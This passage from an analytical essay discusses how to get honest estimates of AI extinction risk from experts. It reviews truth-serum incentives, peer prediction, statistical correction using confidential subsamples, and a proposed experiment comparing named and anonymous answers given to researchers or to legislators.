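In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), forecasters report one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and the others earn money according to how much closer they each moved the forecast to the final one. The final forecast is used in place of the true outcome because the last forecaster has seen the most reports. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything for moving the forecast, which discourages lazy agreement. But the proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that the forecasters started from the same view and have no stake beyond the payment. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a related design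 in which people can also submit evidence without stating a probability. That might suit an expert who is willing to share a test result but not to estimate the probability of extinction.

Most methods of this kind were not designed for people who want to influence policy. Lehmann notes that they assume respondents don't care how their answers are used, and that political advisers usually do care. Experimenters have also found that people exploit the payments these methods offer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a trial of peer prediction in which participants played many rounds and soon coordinated on false answers that paid more than the truth. Participants paid a flat fee were more honest.

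### Telling people that honesty pays

Researchers have had more success telling respondents that honest answers will earn more, usually without explaining the truth serum behind the claim. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, emailed 5,964 American academic psychologists to ask whether they had ever engaged in ten dubious practices, and received 2,155 anonymous responses. They told a random group that they would donate more to a charity of the respondent's choice if the truth serum judged her answers more truthful, and linked to the article describing it. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

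In the truth-serum group, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the control group. The truth-serum group also admitted more often to presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it (35.0% versus 27.0%) and to falsifying data (1.7% versus 0.6%), although the last difference is small enough that chance could explain it. Admission rates for most of the other practices differed little between the groups. The effect was generally larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if people had been hiding them.

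This suggests that anonymity alone didn't make the psychologists fully honest. AI experts might likewise still shade their estimates in an anonymous survey, and a promise linked to a charity might reduce this. But the psychologists had something to be ashamed of, whereas an AI expert who overstates the risk to win support for regulation may be proud of it. She may also care more about the regulation than about a small donation.

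Other experiments suggest that the promise can counteract a known bias. In one that Lehmann describes, people who had to donate real money gave away 44% of their earnings. People who only said what they would donate named 77%, or 47% if they were told that honesty would pay. In another, the promise removed only part of a similar bias, and only among women and among inexperienced participants. *Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) found that truth-serum incentives made no difference to ordinary questions about health and happiness. When the researchers introduced a bias by preselecting an answer, the incentives reduced it for questions about well-being.

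Explaining the payments may even do harm. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) cites a finding that people report more accurate beliefs when researchers tell them that honesty maximises their earnings than when researchers describe the scoring formula. With the truth serum, though, honesty maximises earnings only if other respondents are honest too. AI researchers can work this out, and those who do may trust the organisers less. A newer method, peer betting, has done well in a trial where researchers explained the rewards in full, and in theory larger rewards can outweigh a motive to lie. But it handles only yes-or-no answers. In an early version of his review, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend any of these methods for policy or business.

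### Correcting the answers afterwards

Organisers can also accept that experts shade their estimates and try to correct for it. This is straightforward when outcomes are available. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports its experts' median forecasts alongside versions adjusted for their measured pessimism. The adjustment is the same whether or not the pessimism is honest. Without outcomes, an organiser has to estimate the size of the shading in some other way.

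One approach is to sort respondents by their known interests, such as owning shares in an AI company or campaigning for a ban. If shareholders average 5% and everybody else 10%, the gap might reflect honest disagreement, because people who think AI is dangerous are less likely to buy the shares. Adjusting the shareholders' answers upwards might therefore remove that disagreement. Sorting is more useful when the organisers also vary the conditions under which people answer. If shareholders' estimates rise when they answer in confidence and other people's don't, the shareholders' beliefs can't explain the change.

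A confidential subsample can make a named survey much more informative. Take the earlier example of 1,000 experts whose beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds and whose individual offsets have a standard deviation of 0.7. With a shared offset that was uncertain by 0.7, their named answers carried less information than five honest ones. Suppose 100 of them, chosen at random, also answer in confidence. The organisers subtract each of these experts' named answers from the confidential one, average the differences, and add the result to the average of all 1,000 named answers. If the confidential answers are honest, the corrected estimate is as precise as a survey of about 340 honest experts, compared with 100 if the organisers used the confidential answers alone. But if the confidential answers contain a shared offset that is uncertain by 0.35, the corrected estimate is only as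 precise as about 17 honest answers. Even a perfect correction recovers only what experts believe, and their colleagues' shading may already have influenced those beliefs.

Finally, organisers can ask experts what their colleagues privately believe, which feels less like a confession. John and colleagues asked what share of psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what share of those would admit it. Dividing the share who actually admitted a practice by the share expected to admit it gives a corrected estimate. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* applied the method to doctoral candidates, 31% of whom admitted to gift authorship (crediting someone who hasn't earned it). The candidates estimated that 40% of their colleagues had done it and that only 42% of those would say so, which gives a corrected rate of 73%. These three figures for gift authorship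 differ widely, so the result depends mostly on which one a reader trusts.

An AI survey could use the same questions to ask experts whether they have ever publicly stated a probability they didn't believe. The answers would show how many had done so, but not how often. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* recounts this criticism of the psychology survey, which counted someone who had broken a rule once the same as someone who broke it regularly.

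Predictions about colleagues can also improve a forecast when everyone is honest. In *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Kong (2024) imagines two weather forecasters who say 70% and 30%. If both expected the other to say 30%, the one who said 70% presumably knows something extra. Kong shows that, for two forecasters with independent evidence, also asking what each expects the other to say can reduce the worst-case error from at least 15 percentage points to about 5. But experts on AI risk may be wrong about how much their colleagues hide, as Rob Bensinger was when he predicted the results of his own poll. Campaigners can also distort their predictions about colleagues. And if organisers pay members of a small panel for predicting its median, some may change their own answers to make their predictions come true, so the organisers should leave each expert's answer out of the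 median she predicts.

### An experiment on names and audiences

A single experiment could measure how much reputation and policy aims each affect the answers. The organisers would recruit 1,000 AI researchers, record their views on regulation, and then ask them all for the probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. They would tell a random half that their names would appear beside their answers, and promise the other half confidentiality. Within each half, they would tell a random half that legislators would receive the results within a month, and the rest that only the participating researchers would see the results for the next five years. The organisers would have to keep all these promises, so until the five years were up, they could share the comparison between the two audiences only with the participants. Anyone who had both the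 comparison and the legislators' results could work out the researchers-only estimates.

Participants should learn which group they are in only after agreeing to take part, and the organisers should count how many then drop out of each group. The table shows some possible results, with invented median estimates.

| Unnamed, for researchers | Named, for researchers | Unnamed, for legislators | Named, for legislators | Likely explanation |
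|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% | Experts understate the risk to protect their reputations or jobs |
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 16% | Experts overstate the risk to influence policy |
| 10% | 5% | 16% | 8% | Experts do both, and the effects partly cancel |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | Experts fear that legislators will think them extreme |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Neither names nor audience changes the typical answer |

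In the third row, an ordinary survey that sent named answers to legislators would report 8%, close to the confidential 10% only because two kinds of shading happen to offset each other. If answers vary as much as in the earlier example, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 in log-odds from either names or audience. A downward shift of that size would turn 10% into 7.6%. The experiment would be as likely to detect that the effect of names depends on the audience, as in the fourth row, if that effect differed between audiences by about twice as much, or 0.6.

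If the medians are all the same, the organisers should compare experts with different views on regulation. When legislators are the audience, supporters of strict rules might raise their estimates while opponents lower theirs, which would leave the median at 10% but make the answers more spread out than those written for researchers. If named answers are less spread out than unnamed ones, experts are probably moving towards a number they consider acceptable.

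The organisers could also use Braghieri's test of how informative the answers are. Before assigning groups, they could record facts that should correlate with a researcher's real beliefs, such as whether she has turned down a job because of safety concerns. If anonymous answers predict these facts better than named ones do, attaching names makes the answers less informative, even if the medians match. If every group's answers predict the facts equally well, and neither supporters nor opponents of regulation give different estimates from one group to another, readers would have little reason to correct similar surveys for reputation or audience. The main exception would be well-known experts who have stated a number so often that they repeat it regardless of who asks.
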